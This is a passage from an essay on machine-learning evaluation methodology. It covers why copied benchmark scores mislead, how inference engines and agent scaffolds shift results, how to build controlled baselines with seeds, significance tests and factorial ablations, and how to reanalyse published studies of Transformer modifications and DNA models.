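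The effects of hardware and evaluation program are harder to judge. AIME'24 scores vary so much between seeds that five averages of ten runs each would be spread over about 4 points by chance alone, so hardware may explain only part of the 8-point spread between clusters. The 4.5-point difference between evaluation programs is based on only three runs with each.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then reran a number of published models with one evaluation program on one type of hardware, choosing good sampling settings for each. Several of these models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and their developers had trained them further with reinforcement learning. These are averages over ten runs:

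| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but in the rerun none of their three models was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR, however, gained about 8 points on both tests. The rerun made it possible to tell a real improvement from doubtful ones, which the published scores did not.

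Evaluation code can also change the score after the model has finished. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a test like the BLEU rescoring. Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 school mathematics problems once, and three rules extracted the final answers from the same text. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%, and taking the number after a special marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "the answer is" gave only 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working.

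Researchers would probably notice that something was wrong with a score of 54.59%, but they could easily miss the 2.5-point gap between the other two rules, which is as large as many improvements papers claim.

Prompts can matter as much. The same book reports an experiment in which the prompt contained five worked examples before each multiple-choice question. Changing only the order of the examples moved accuracy from 35.8% to 69.8%. The experiment covered one model and five orders, so it does not show how large the effect usually is, but a paper that reports only the number of examples has not fully described its prompt.

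Even with the prompt and sampling fixed, the software that runs the model can change the result. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models in five inference engines, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware the same, and compared the results with those from a standard reference program. The largest gap was 16.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored 78.47% on the school mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.87% in the Ollama engine.

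Most of that gap came from two hidden defaults. Ollama penalized the model for repeating words, which hurts step-by-step reasoning, and added an extra token at the start of the prompt. Three of the other engines came within 0.25 points of the reference. Smaller differences remained even after Pape and colleagues corrected such defaults, because engines round numbers differently and a single different token can change the rest of an answer.

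Changing the engine usually kept the models in the same order, matching the reference program's order in 19 of 20 cases, though most of the models' scores were already far apart. The risk that a different engine changes the order is greatest when a paper claims a lead of a point or less. Readers often cannot check which engine a paper used, because among 2,257 papers that ran language models locally and released no code, only 36% named it.

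### Agent scaffolds

Many recent benchmarks test agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as fixing a bug in a large program. To do this, a model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, returns the results of its actions and determines when the run ends. A table that lists only the model's name leaves out the scaffold, which is part of the system being tested.

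*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) cites results on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a scaffold made by the model's developer. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models with the standard scaffold. These figures come from a public leaderboard, so the two runs may have differed in ways other than the scaffold.

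A more controlled test found smaller effects for two of three models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran each model with three scaffolds on the same 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were close to the maximum score, which left little room for a scaffold to help. Inkling scored 7.5 points lower with its worst scaffold than with its best. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Kimi K3 with Pi and lower with the other two scaffolds, although these gaps are small enough to be noise.

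Copied scores may also come from different versions of a benchmark. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to make SWE-Bench Pro V2, so scores on the two are no more comparable than scores on the two versions of the 2014 translation test.

Small tests can exaggerate the effect of scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold option moved a model's score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 0.267, or four tasks. But repeating one of the runs with no changes moved the score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks.

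*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far agent rankings can be trusted on 22 benchmarks. It defines reliability as the variance due to lasting differences divided by that variance plus noise, so 1 is perfect. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994. Rankings of the models themselves, based on the same results, had reliabilities from 0.148 to 0.841. Adding tasks would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tried too few scaffolds.

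The evidence on whether scaffolds change rankings is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds in which scores shifted but the order of the systems stayed stable. Whether a ranking holds probably depends on how close the models' scores are and how much the scaffolds differ. Some developers now make this easier to check. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on the model of that name, gives results for several scaffolds and states the temperature, the number of runs per task and the step limit.

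### When copying is defensible

Sometimes other researchers can't run an earlier model because its developers never released it, or because it is too expensive to retrain. Researchers who compared five coreference systems, for example, found the largest too expensive to retrain. In such cases, a copied score is better than no baseline, provided the table marks it as copied. Marie and colleagues would allow the comparison only if both teams computed their scores in exactly the same way, with a tool that guarantees it.

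Copying scores can work well where a whole field has agreed on a scoring tool. Post gives the example of English parsing, in which a program works out a sentence's grammatical structure. Parsing researchers adopted one scoring program with a file of fixed settings, and have safely compared scores across papers for decades. The agreement covers only the scoring, so the systems may still differ in training data and tuning.

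Like a difference in training, a mismatch in scoring is less serious if it favors the system that loses. Ignoring capitals did not lower BLEU in any of Post's twelve translation directions, so it cannot explain why an old system's copied case-insensitive score is lower than a new system's case-sensitive score.

Researchers can make their scores safer for others to copy by publishing results for every test item. Later teams can then run a significance test without rerunning the model, as Pape and colleagues recommend. For models offered only through an online service, they also recommend recording the provider, the exact model name, the date and all the settings, because the provider may change hidden parts of the system. A rerun a year later might test a different system under the same name, and the old score could be the only record of the original.

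## How to build a baseline that changes only the method

Researchers usually have to train a controlled baseline themselves. Only about a quarter of the novelty claims in Türkoğlu's study were supported by a comparison with one.

In an invented example, a team sorts customer messages by topic. The old system averages the token vectors from a pretrained encoder and picks a topic from the average. The team replaces the averaging with a layer that learns to give some tokens more weight than others. The team also uses a newer encoder and trains for twice as long. The new system scores 86.0, compared with the old system's published score of 81.0.

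### State the claim, then reproduce the old score

The team first writes down the claim that, with the newer encoder and longer training, the weighting layer is more accurate than averaging. The claim specifies the one factor that will change, the setup that will stay fixed, and the score that will be used to compare the two methods. Writing it down first also makes it harder to pick the most flattering comparison afterwards.

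Next, they run the old system in their own code, with the old encoder and the shorter training. It scores 79.3, below the published 81.0. They find that their averaging step includes the blank tokens that pad short messages to a standard length. Once they fix this, the system scores 80.9, which is close enough. The mistake affected averaging but not the new layer, so it would have weakened the baseline in every later comparison. Porada and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their five coreference systems.

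The check also guards against a conflict of interest, because a published score is a target that the researchers did not choose. Dahl and colleagues note that the paper introducing a technique is usually the main source of evidence for it, and that the same researchers often control the baselines.

### Give the old method every other improvement

The team now gives the averaging system the newer encoder and the longer training. Its score rises from 80.9 to 84.8, so the encoder and training, not the new layer, account for most of the 5-point gap.

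*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) recommends measuring the effect of every change, including changes to training. It cites results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where a package of training improvements and a wider network added 3 percentage points of accuracy, while choosing the best architecture added less than 1.

The weighting layer also adds a million parameters to a system that has 150 million. To test whether the extra parameters alone raise the score, the team puts an ordinary layer with a million parameters after the averaging. The score stays at 84.8, so they leave that layer out.

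### Choose what to match

Two systems often cannot be equal in size, data, computation and time all at once. The right quantity to match depends on the claim.

| Quantity to match | Suits a claim about | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Memory | Computation, which grows with longer inputs |
| Training tokens | Learning from a fixed amount of text | Computation per token |
| Arithmetic operations | Computation on any hardware | Time spent moving data in memory |
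| Training time | Practical cost | Quality of the software and hardware |

Parameter count, operation count and running time can give very different estimates of a model's cost. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, split the layers of a ResNet-50 into smaller ones, which reduced the number of operations but made the network slower. Removing its normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network, saved a lot of time but barely changed the operation count. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) concludes that no single measure of cost is enough, and gives the example of sparse models, which have a huge number of parameters but use only some of them for each input.

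Matching training time makes sense only if both systems run on the same hardware. Dahl and colleagues' AlgoPerf benchmark therefore fixes the hardware and measures how long each training algorithm takes to reach a set error rate.

In the example, the weighting layer slows training by 3%. The team matches the amount of training data and also reports the training time. The choice between matching data and matching time would matter more for a much slower method, such as Muon.

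### Tune both sides

The team tried 20 settings while developing the new system, so they now try 20 settings from the same ranges for the averaging system. The averaging system's score rises from 84.8 to 85.2.

Tuning can matter even for a seemingly minor choice, such as the random values a network starts with. *HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two arrangements of normalization layers in a language model. Pre-Norm, the usual one, normalizes the input to each part of a layer. HybridNorm normalizes some vectors inside the attention step and moves the other normalization to a later point. The paper trains both with three schemes for the starting values and measures perplexity on web text (lower is better).

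| Starting values | Pre-Norm | HybridNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.29 | 20.44 |
| Depth-scaled | 20.49 | 20.40 |
| Megatron | 20.44 | 20.00 |

Pre-Norm does better than HybridNorm when both use the first scheme, and worse when both use either of the others. In their main experiments, Zhuo and colleagues gave each arrangement its own best scheme, which leaves HybridNorm ahead by 0.29.

### Repeat the runs and test the difference

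Researchers who train each system once assume that a second run would give the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares repeating a run to measuring an object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. The spread in scores between runs of the same system is the noise floor, and a gap between two systems that is smaller than this spread is weak evidence that they differ.

*Physics of Language Models* trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight random seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the order of the training data stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed.

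The team trains each system with five seeds:

| | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 85.0, 85.4, 84.9, 85.5, 85.2 | 85.2 | 0.25 |
| Weighting layer | 85.8, 85.9, 85.7, 86.3, 85.8 | 85.9 | 0.23 |

Welch's t-test divides the gap between the means by the uncertainty in that gap:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀) = 0.7 / 0.155 ≈ 4.5

Here x̄ is the mean, s the standard deviation and n the number of runs. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.3 to 1.1 points. These results support the claim that the weighting layer helps, but it adds 0.7 points rather than the 5 that the published scores suggested.

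*ReScraper* (2026) includes a test of this kind, comparing two ways of cleaning web text by training a small language model five times on each version. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, and every run of the better method beat every run of the other. The paper's main table reports one run of each, with a gap of 0.0140, slightly larger than the 0.0123 gap between the five-run averages.

Pairing runs can make a test more sensitive. The two systems in each pair share a seed and the order of the training data, and the researchers test the differences within pairs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this with three seeds for a 3-billion-parameter model. The baseline scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, a range of 0.5 points, but the gains over it were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7, a range of 0.2.

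If repeated training would take too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of a single run. This takes almost no extra compute, but it is only a substitute for repeated runs because the checkpoints all share the same initial weights and data order.

### Add one change, remove one, or test every combination

The team now wants to know how much each of their three changes contributed. They could add each change alone to the old system, or remove each change alone from the full system. In a full factorial design, they would test every combination. Suppose they do this and get the following average scores, with both sides tuned:

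| Encoder and training | Averaging | Weighting layer | Gain from the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old encoder, short training | 81.0 | 82.6 | 1.6 |
| Old encoder, long training | 81.6 | 83.4 | 1.8 |
| New encoder, short training | 83.8 | 84.4 | 0.6 |
| New encoder, long training | 85.2 | 85.9 | 0.7 |

The three designs give different answers from the same scores:

| Change | Added to the old system | Removed from the full system | Average over all combinations |
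|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting layer | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| New encoder | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Longer training | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The weighting layer looks more useful than longer training when the team adds changes, and less useful when they remove them, because the changes interact. The layer helps mostly by ignoring filler words, which the new encoder already handles well. The new encoder also needs longer training to reach its best score, while the old encoder gains little from it.

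Adding the layer to the old system measures the method's effect in the old setup. Replacing the layer with averaging in the full system measures its effect in the new setup. The team's claim is about the new setup, so the relevant figure is 0.7. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (2026) draws a similar distinction by testing a language model with six kinds of background information together, with each kind missing, and with each kind alone. Leaving one kind out estimates what it contributes alongside the others, while providing only that kind estimates how informative it is by itself.

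Designs that remove or add one component at a time need fewer runs than a factorial design, but each can miss interactions between components. If two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look useless even though the system needs one of them. If two components work only together, adding either one alone to the baseline has no effect. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives this second problem as a reason to use a factorial design.

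The disadvantage of a factorial design is the number of systems it requires. With k changes, a full factorial takes 2^k systems, while adding or removing one change at a time takes k + 1. That is 8 versus 4 systems for three changes, and 64 versus 7 for six. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* compromised by testing 8 of the 16 combinations of four components. The researchers chose the 8 so that no component's average effect would be mixed up with an interaction between two components, but some of those interactions are mixed up with one another.

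A factorial design also needs fewer runs, because every run contributes to the estimate for every change. With one run per combination, the average effect of the weighting layer compares four runs with four others, which gives a standard error of about 0.7σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. To get the same precision by removing one change at a time, the team would need four runs of each of four systems, or 16 runs instead of 8.

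Medical researchers use factorial designs for this reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* contrasts them with "dismantling" trials, which remove a component of a treatment, and "additive" trials, which add one. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy (MOST) to optimize an HIV care continuum* describes a plan to test five components in one experiment with 512 people, and estimates that five separate experiments would need 2,560.

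This saving applies only to the average effect. In the example, the weighting layer's average effect is 1.2 points, which overstates its effect with the new encoder and understates it with the old one. When interactions are large, researchers need enough runs of the combinations they care about. Testing several changes also makes a false positive more likely, so *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends correcting for the number of comparisons.

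### Narang and colleagues' test of Transformer modifications

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang, Fedus and colleagues applied many of these steps to dozens of proposed improvements to the Transformer. Their baseline was the original 2017 design with two later improvements, so that new modifications would not get credit for beating an outdated model. It had 223 million parameters and scored comparably to similar published models. They put every modification into the same code and trained it on the same data, keeping the number of either parameters or operations roughly equal.

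To measure how much the loss varied between runs, they trained each model five times for an eighth of the full training length. The baseline's loss was 2.182, with a standard deviation of 0.005. SwiGLU, which changes one formula in each layer slightly, lowered the loss to 2.127, a drop far larger than the variation between runs.

Most of the modifications did not help. Those that did usually were small changes like SwiGLU, made the model larger or slower, or came from researchers who had used the same code. The Switch Transformer, one of the larger models, shows why it matters what the baseline matches. It lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.758 with only 5% more operations than the baseline, but it had about five times as many parameters.

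To check whether their own mistakes could explain the failures, Narang and colleagues asked the developers of 12 techniques to review the new code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

Poor tuning is harder to rule out, because nearly all the models used the same settings. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations for one modification, the Universal Transformer. Its early loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265 but stayed above the baseline's 2.182. Other modifications might have improved more with tuning.

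"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" recommends trying a new modification in several code bases and on varied tasks, keeping settings fixed where possible, and reporting the mean and standard deviation over several runs. Keeping settings fixed shows whether a modification helps someone who adds it without retuning. Comparing the designs at their best requires tuning each one separately.

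### The 2026 update

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. The paper describes 20 modifications, but its results table lists 19 plus the baseline. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters, trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same recipe, and used an amount of computation within 0.13% of the baseline's.

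Serious problems don't always show up in training loss, so the comparison used average accuracy on 12 tests of language understanding and knowledge. Sigmoid Attention, one of the modifications, had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline's, but its average accuracy was 0.32, compared with the baseline's 0.48.

Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline with three seeds, which gave a mean of 0.4829 and a standard deviation of 0.00208. They then computed a z-score for each modification, its distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations, and treated scores beyond 2 in either direction as nominally significant. By this standard, six modifications were better than the baseline, six were worse, and seven did not differ significantly from it.

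With 19 tests, some of these results could be luck. If no modification had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Two improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant.

They then trained 3-billion-parameter versions of some of the models. HybridNorm training broke down with all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000. Three failures so close together are unlikely to be chance, though a different training recipe might have prevented them.

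Softpick and six other modifications finished training and beat the larger baseline by 0.009 to 0.017. Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, so the seven gains are not independent. If the baseline's score was unusually low, all seven gains are too large.

### How strong is the evidence?

The z-scores overstate the evidence because they treat the baseline's mean and standard deviation as exact, although both come from only three runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 0.00208 from three runs is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.013.

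Psychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a few other people. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person who experiences tastes when hearing words, explains that z-scores exaggerate how unusual the patient is when the comparison group is small. It uses a modified t-test instead. For one run x and n baseline runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s, the formula is

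t = (x − x̄) / (s √(1 + 1/n))

The 1/n term accounts for the uncertainty in the baseline mean. The t-distribution accounts for the uncertainty in s by making large values more likely by chance than a normal distribution does. *Improving the Ability to Write Persuasive Texts in a Boy with Autism* uses the same test with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2 for three baseline runs.

HybridNorm had one run at 1.2 billion parameters and scored 0.4896, or 0.0067 above the baseline:

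t = 0.0067 / (0.00208 × √(4/3)) ≈ 2.8

With two degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is 1 − t/√(t² + 2), which is about 0.11. This is not significant even before correcting for 19 tests. Zhao and colleagues reported 0.027 after the correction.

The table shows the new test's results for the four improvements that had one run each. Softpick and QK-Norm had three runs each, so their rows show Zhao and colleagues' own Welch tests.

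| Modification | Runs | First score | Reported z | t | p before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 3 | 0.4922 | 4.47 | 6.36 | 0.005 |
| HybridNorm | 1 | 0.4896 | 3.19 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| QK-Norm | 3 | 0.4882 | 2.51 | 4.39 | 0.015 |
| Sandwich Norm | 1 | 0.4880 | 2.45 | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| ReLU² | 1 | 0.4878 | 2.36 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Selective Attention | 1 | 0.4874 | 2.15 | 1.9 | 0.20 |

With only three baseline runs, a single run of a modification would have to beat the baseline by about 0.010 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the 19 modifications did. This test may be too strict because it ignores the variation among the repeated runs of Softpick and QK-Norm. Pooling all nine repeated runs gives a standard deviation of about 0.0017 with six degrees of freedom. HybridNorm's p-value then falls to about 0.013, but the Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.25.

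The evidence of harm is stronger. Zhao and colleagues found that five modifications were significantly worse after correction. Three of these remain significant under the stricter test because their losses are large, between 0.06 and 0.16.

The case for Softpick is much stronger than the case for HybridNorm. Its three runs scored 0.4922, 0.4905 and 0.4931, all above the best baseline run of 0.4853. Zhao and colleagues did not correct its Welch p-value of 0.0053 for multiple comparisons, arguing that a test of one method does not depend on how many others they tried. But they chose Softpick for extra runs because it was the strongest modification of its kind. Correcting for 19 comparisons would raise the p-value to 0.10, and the result would no longer be significant.

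That correction is probably too strict. If they chose Softpick because of its first score, the other two runs are a fresh test. Those runs average 0.4918, almost the same as the first, and comparing them alone with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of about 0.02. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the reported z-score suggests.

### Whether the modifications match the published ones

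The Softpick result has another problem, because the modification that Zhao and colleagues tested is not the published one. In attention, each token gets a score x, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define a replacement:

weightᵢ = max(e^(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues instead computed max(softmax(x)ᵢ − 1/n, 0), where n is now the number of tokens. This sets a token's weight to zero if its softmax weight is no higher than average, whereas the published formula does so if the token's score is zero or below.

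The results differ as well. Zuhri and colleagues found that their Softpick roughly matched softmax in a model with 340 million parameters but did worse in one with 1.8 billion. Softpick scored 43.5 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 49.4 for softmax. Zhao and colleagues' gain therefore supports their own formula but does not replicate the published method.

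HybridNorm has a similar mismatch. Zhao and colleagues normalized the input to the attention step, while the published version normalizes three sets of vectors inside it. Their version corresponds to Pre-Post, which Zhuo and colleagues tested separately. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, Pre-Post scored 52.4, the published HybridNorm 53.4 and Pre-Norm 52.0.

Zhuo and colleagues also trained the published version of HybridNorm successfully with 29 layers, one more than in the model that failed. Their model had 543 million parameters, so this result does not prove that HybridNorm would have worked with 3 billion. But the failure is evidence against Pre-Post under one recipe, and the published version might have trained normally.

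Checks like those in the invented example could have caught both mismatches. Zhao and colleagues reproduced their baseline on different hardware and got almost the same average score (0.4821 instead of 0.4820), but this did not test the code for the modifications. They could have tried to reproduce a published result for each modification, or asked its developers to review the code, as Narang and colleagues did.

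More runs would address the statistical problem. Four improvements had only one run, and adding two to each would take eight more runs, each about 16 hours on a machine with eight accelerators. Zhao and colleagues write that this was beyond their budget. Even three runs per side would be too few to detect small gains. With a standard deviation of 0.0017, an observed gain of 0.005 would have a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after correcting for 19 tests. With five runs per side, the same gain would have a p-value of about 0.001 and would still be significant after the correction.

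## What a controlled comparison cannot settle

A controlled baseline removes confounds, but it measures a method's gain only in the setup tested. In the invented example, the weighting layer added 0.7 points with one encoder, one training length and one collection of customer messages. A team with a larger encoder, or with messages in another language, would have to measure the gain again or assume it carries over. Researchers also cannot hold some factors fixed one at a time, and many groups cannot afford the training runs.

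### Effects that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares LSTMs with Transformers at increasing amounts of training computation. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A researcher who ran only the small experiments would have picked the right architecture but underestimated its advantage almost fourfold. The choice between Adam and SGD, an older and simpler optimizer, seemed to matter about equally at every scale.

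Researchers can repeat a comparison at several model sizes and look for a trend, but the trend may not hold at untested sizes. For example, one Transformer modification that looked helpful at 1.2 billion parameters failed to train at 3 billion.

### Encoder-decoders and decoders at five sizes

In an encoder-decoder language model, the decoder uses the encoder's vectors as it writes the output. Most current language models have only a decoder. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, attribute this mostly to the success of the GPT models, since nobody had rigorously compared how the two designs scale.

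They trained both designs from scratch at about 150 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained every model on 1.6 trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open text collection, then fine-tuned it on FLAN, a set of more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions. They gave the encoder-decoder most of the recent improvements to decoders, plus an extra normalization step because its training was less stable.

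The table gives average scores on 13 tasks, with no worked examples in the prompt. In the last row, the decoder could read the input in both directions during fine-tuning.

| | 150M | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning: encoder-decoder | 18.1 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 20.0 |
| Before fine-tuning: decoder | 21.1 | 24.4 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| After fine-tuning: encoder-decoder | 31.2 | 48.6 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 59.7 |
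| After fine-tuning: decoder | 30.0 | 43.7 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| After fine-tuning: decoder, two-way input | 33.7 | 50.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 | 63.0 |

Before fine-tuning, the decoder leads at every size, and its lead grows from 3.0 points to 11.1. After fine-tuning, the encoder-decoder beats the ordinary decoder at four of the five sizes. Which architecture does better therefore depends heavily on when the models are tested. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decoder's early lead comes mostly from the tests' resemblance to its training task, continuing a text, and that their prompts did not suit the encoder-decoder.

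The effect of size is clear only before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the encoder-decoder's lead rises and falls as the models grow, and its deficit at 2 billion parameters may be noise. The decoder gains 10 points between 1 and 2 billion parameters but less than 1 point between 2 and 4 billion. Zhang and colleagues report only the best result for each fine-tuned model and do not report the spread between runs, so leads of about a point are weak evidence.

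In the last row, the decoder also reads its input in both directions, and after fine-tuning it beats the encoder-decoder at all five sizes, by 1.6 to 6.0 points. With worked examples in the prompt, it wins at four of the five, though usually by about a point or less. The encoder-decoder's advantage after fine-tuning therefore seems to come from reading the input in both directions rather than from having two separate parts. It still needs less computation than a decoder of the same size.

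### Factors that change together

The largest encoder-decoder has 14 layers in each half, and each token passes through only one half. In the largest decoder, every token passes through 32 layers, so at equal size the decoder needs about twice as much computation to train. Researchers can therefore match the number of parameters or the amount of computation, but not both.

Whether models are matched by size or by computation affects the result. When Zhang and colleagues measured how well the pretrained models predicted text, the decoder was consistently better at equal size, but the gap almost disappeared at equal computation. They cite an earlier study in which an encoder-decoder with 11 billion parameters did much better after fine-tuning than a decoder with 4.8 billion. They call giving one model about twice as many parameters "arguably unfair", though it is a reasonable match for someone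 whose budget limits computation and not memory.

The two designs also get different numbers of predictions from the same text, as masked and causal models do. The decoder learns to predict almost every token in a sequence of 2,048. The encoder-decoder receives the first 1,024 as input and learns to predict the other 1,024, so it gets only 0.8 trillion predictions from the same 1.6 trillion tokens. No experiment can remove this difference, because the objective fixes the number of predictions per token. Researchers can, however, run the comparison once with equal amounts of text and once with equal numbers of predictions.

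The other design can do better under a different training objective. Masked diffusion models fill in hidden tokens over several rounds, and *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) estimates how many times as much pretraining computation they need as ordinary language models. Switching from a decoder to an encoder-decoder lowered that multiple by about a fifth, from 7.8 to 6.3, when the model worked on blocks of 16 tokens, and by a similar proportion with blocks of 8 and 32. In the other study, the encoder-decoder did worse during pretraining.

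### The cost of retraining

Zhang and colleagues used up to 256 of Google's TPU v5p chips for up to a month to pretrain each model. Few university groups have comparable hardware. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Only 17% reported pretraining models with fewer than a billion parameters. These figures are rough because the survey recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and is more than two years old. But even if one GPU did as much work as one TPU chip, four GPUs would need more than five years to match 256 chips running for a month.

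A group in this position can run a controlled comparison on small models and accept the uncertainty about larger ones. It can also look for matched pairs, which are pairs of released models that come as close as possible to differing in only one factor. These models are already trained, so the group only has to test them.

### Matched pairs among 40 DNA models

*GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) uses matched pairs to compare models trained on DNA sequences. Papers on these models use different tasks and test procedures, so their scores are hard to compare. GENEB tests 40 models on the same 100 classification tasks, such as recognizing the stretch of DNA where the reading of a gene begins.

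The researchers evaluate every model with the same procedure, called probing. They freeze the model, run each sequence through it, and average its token vectors. They then train a simple classifier, logistic regression, on the averages and repeat this with five seeds. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for guessing. They average the scores within each of 13 task categories and then across categories.

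Testing all the models the same way removes differences in scoring, but not differences in how developers built and trained them. On the 13 tasks where scores varied most, models trained only on human DNA took 1 of the 39 top-three places and 29 of the 39 bottom-three places. The human-only data may not be the cause, because these models also differ from the others in size and architecture. Six of the 13 human-only models have 55 million parameters or fewer and are not ordinary Transformers. None of the 13 has more than 265 million parameters, while the models trained on many species have up to 7 billion.

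Ledneva and colleagues picked 31 pairs of models that share two of three features (architecture, type of training data and tokenization) and differ in the third. They tried to keep the two models' sizes within a factor of two. Two common kinds of tokenization are k-mers, which are pieces of fixed length, and BPE, which uses frequent pieces of varying length. Mamba is an architecture that processes long sequences without attention.

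| What differs | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder or decoder | 6 | Encoder ahead in all six, by 0.002 to 0.127 |
| Decoder or Mamba | 3 | Decoder ahead by 0.119 to 0.149 |
| Encoder or graph Transformer | 2 | Encoder ahead by 0.061 and 0.066 |
| Many species or human only | 6 | Many species ahead in five, by 0.018 on average over all six |
| Many species or mostly microbes | 2 | Many species ahead by 0.081 and 0.088 |
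| Genes of eukaryotes (organisms with cell nuclei) or broad multi-species data | 1 | Eukaryotic genes ahead by 0.063 |
| BPE or k-mers | 6 | BPE ahead by 0.032 in the one decoder pair; nearly level in five encoder pairs |
| Single letters or BPE | 2 | Single letters ahead by 0.033 and 0.038 |
| Other tokenization | 3 | Mixed |

The effect of human-only data now looks far smaller than the top and bottom places suggested. Even the average difference of 0.018 is uncertain, since the two decoder pairs disagree sharply, at +0.071 and −0.051. The 95% interval for the average would run from about −0.02 to +0.06 if the six pairs were independent, but they are not, because the four encoder pairs reuse the same four models. The advantage of multi-species models is more consistent for some kinds of task. They scored higher in all six pairs on chromatin accessibility (whether a stretch of DNA is open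 to other molecules), by 0.076 on average, but 0.025 lower on viruses.

A more closely matched comparison gives a result in the same direction. *Nucleotide Transformer* compares two models from the same family, each with 2.5 billion parameters. The model trained on genomes from many species matched or beat the model trained on human genomes on several tasks, including some based on human data.

Several rows of the table are based on less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. All three Mamba pairs use the same model, designed for circular DNA found outside the chromosomes. If that model is unusually poor for some reason other than its architecture, all three results are misleading. The graph Transformer, microbial and single-letter rows also depend on one model each. The conclusions about eukaryotic genes and about tokenization in decoders rest on a single pair, and Ledneva and colleagues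 warn that the result for eukaryotic genes may reflect how those models were trained.

### Whether the pairs match

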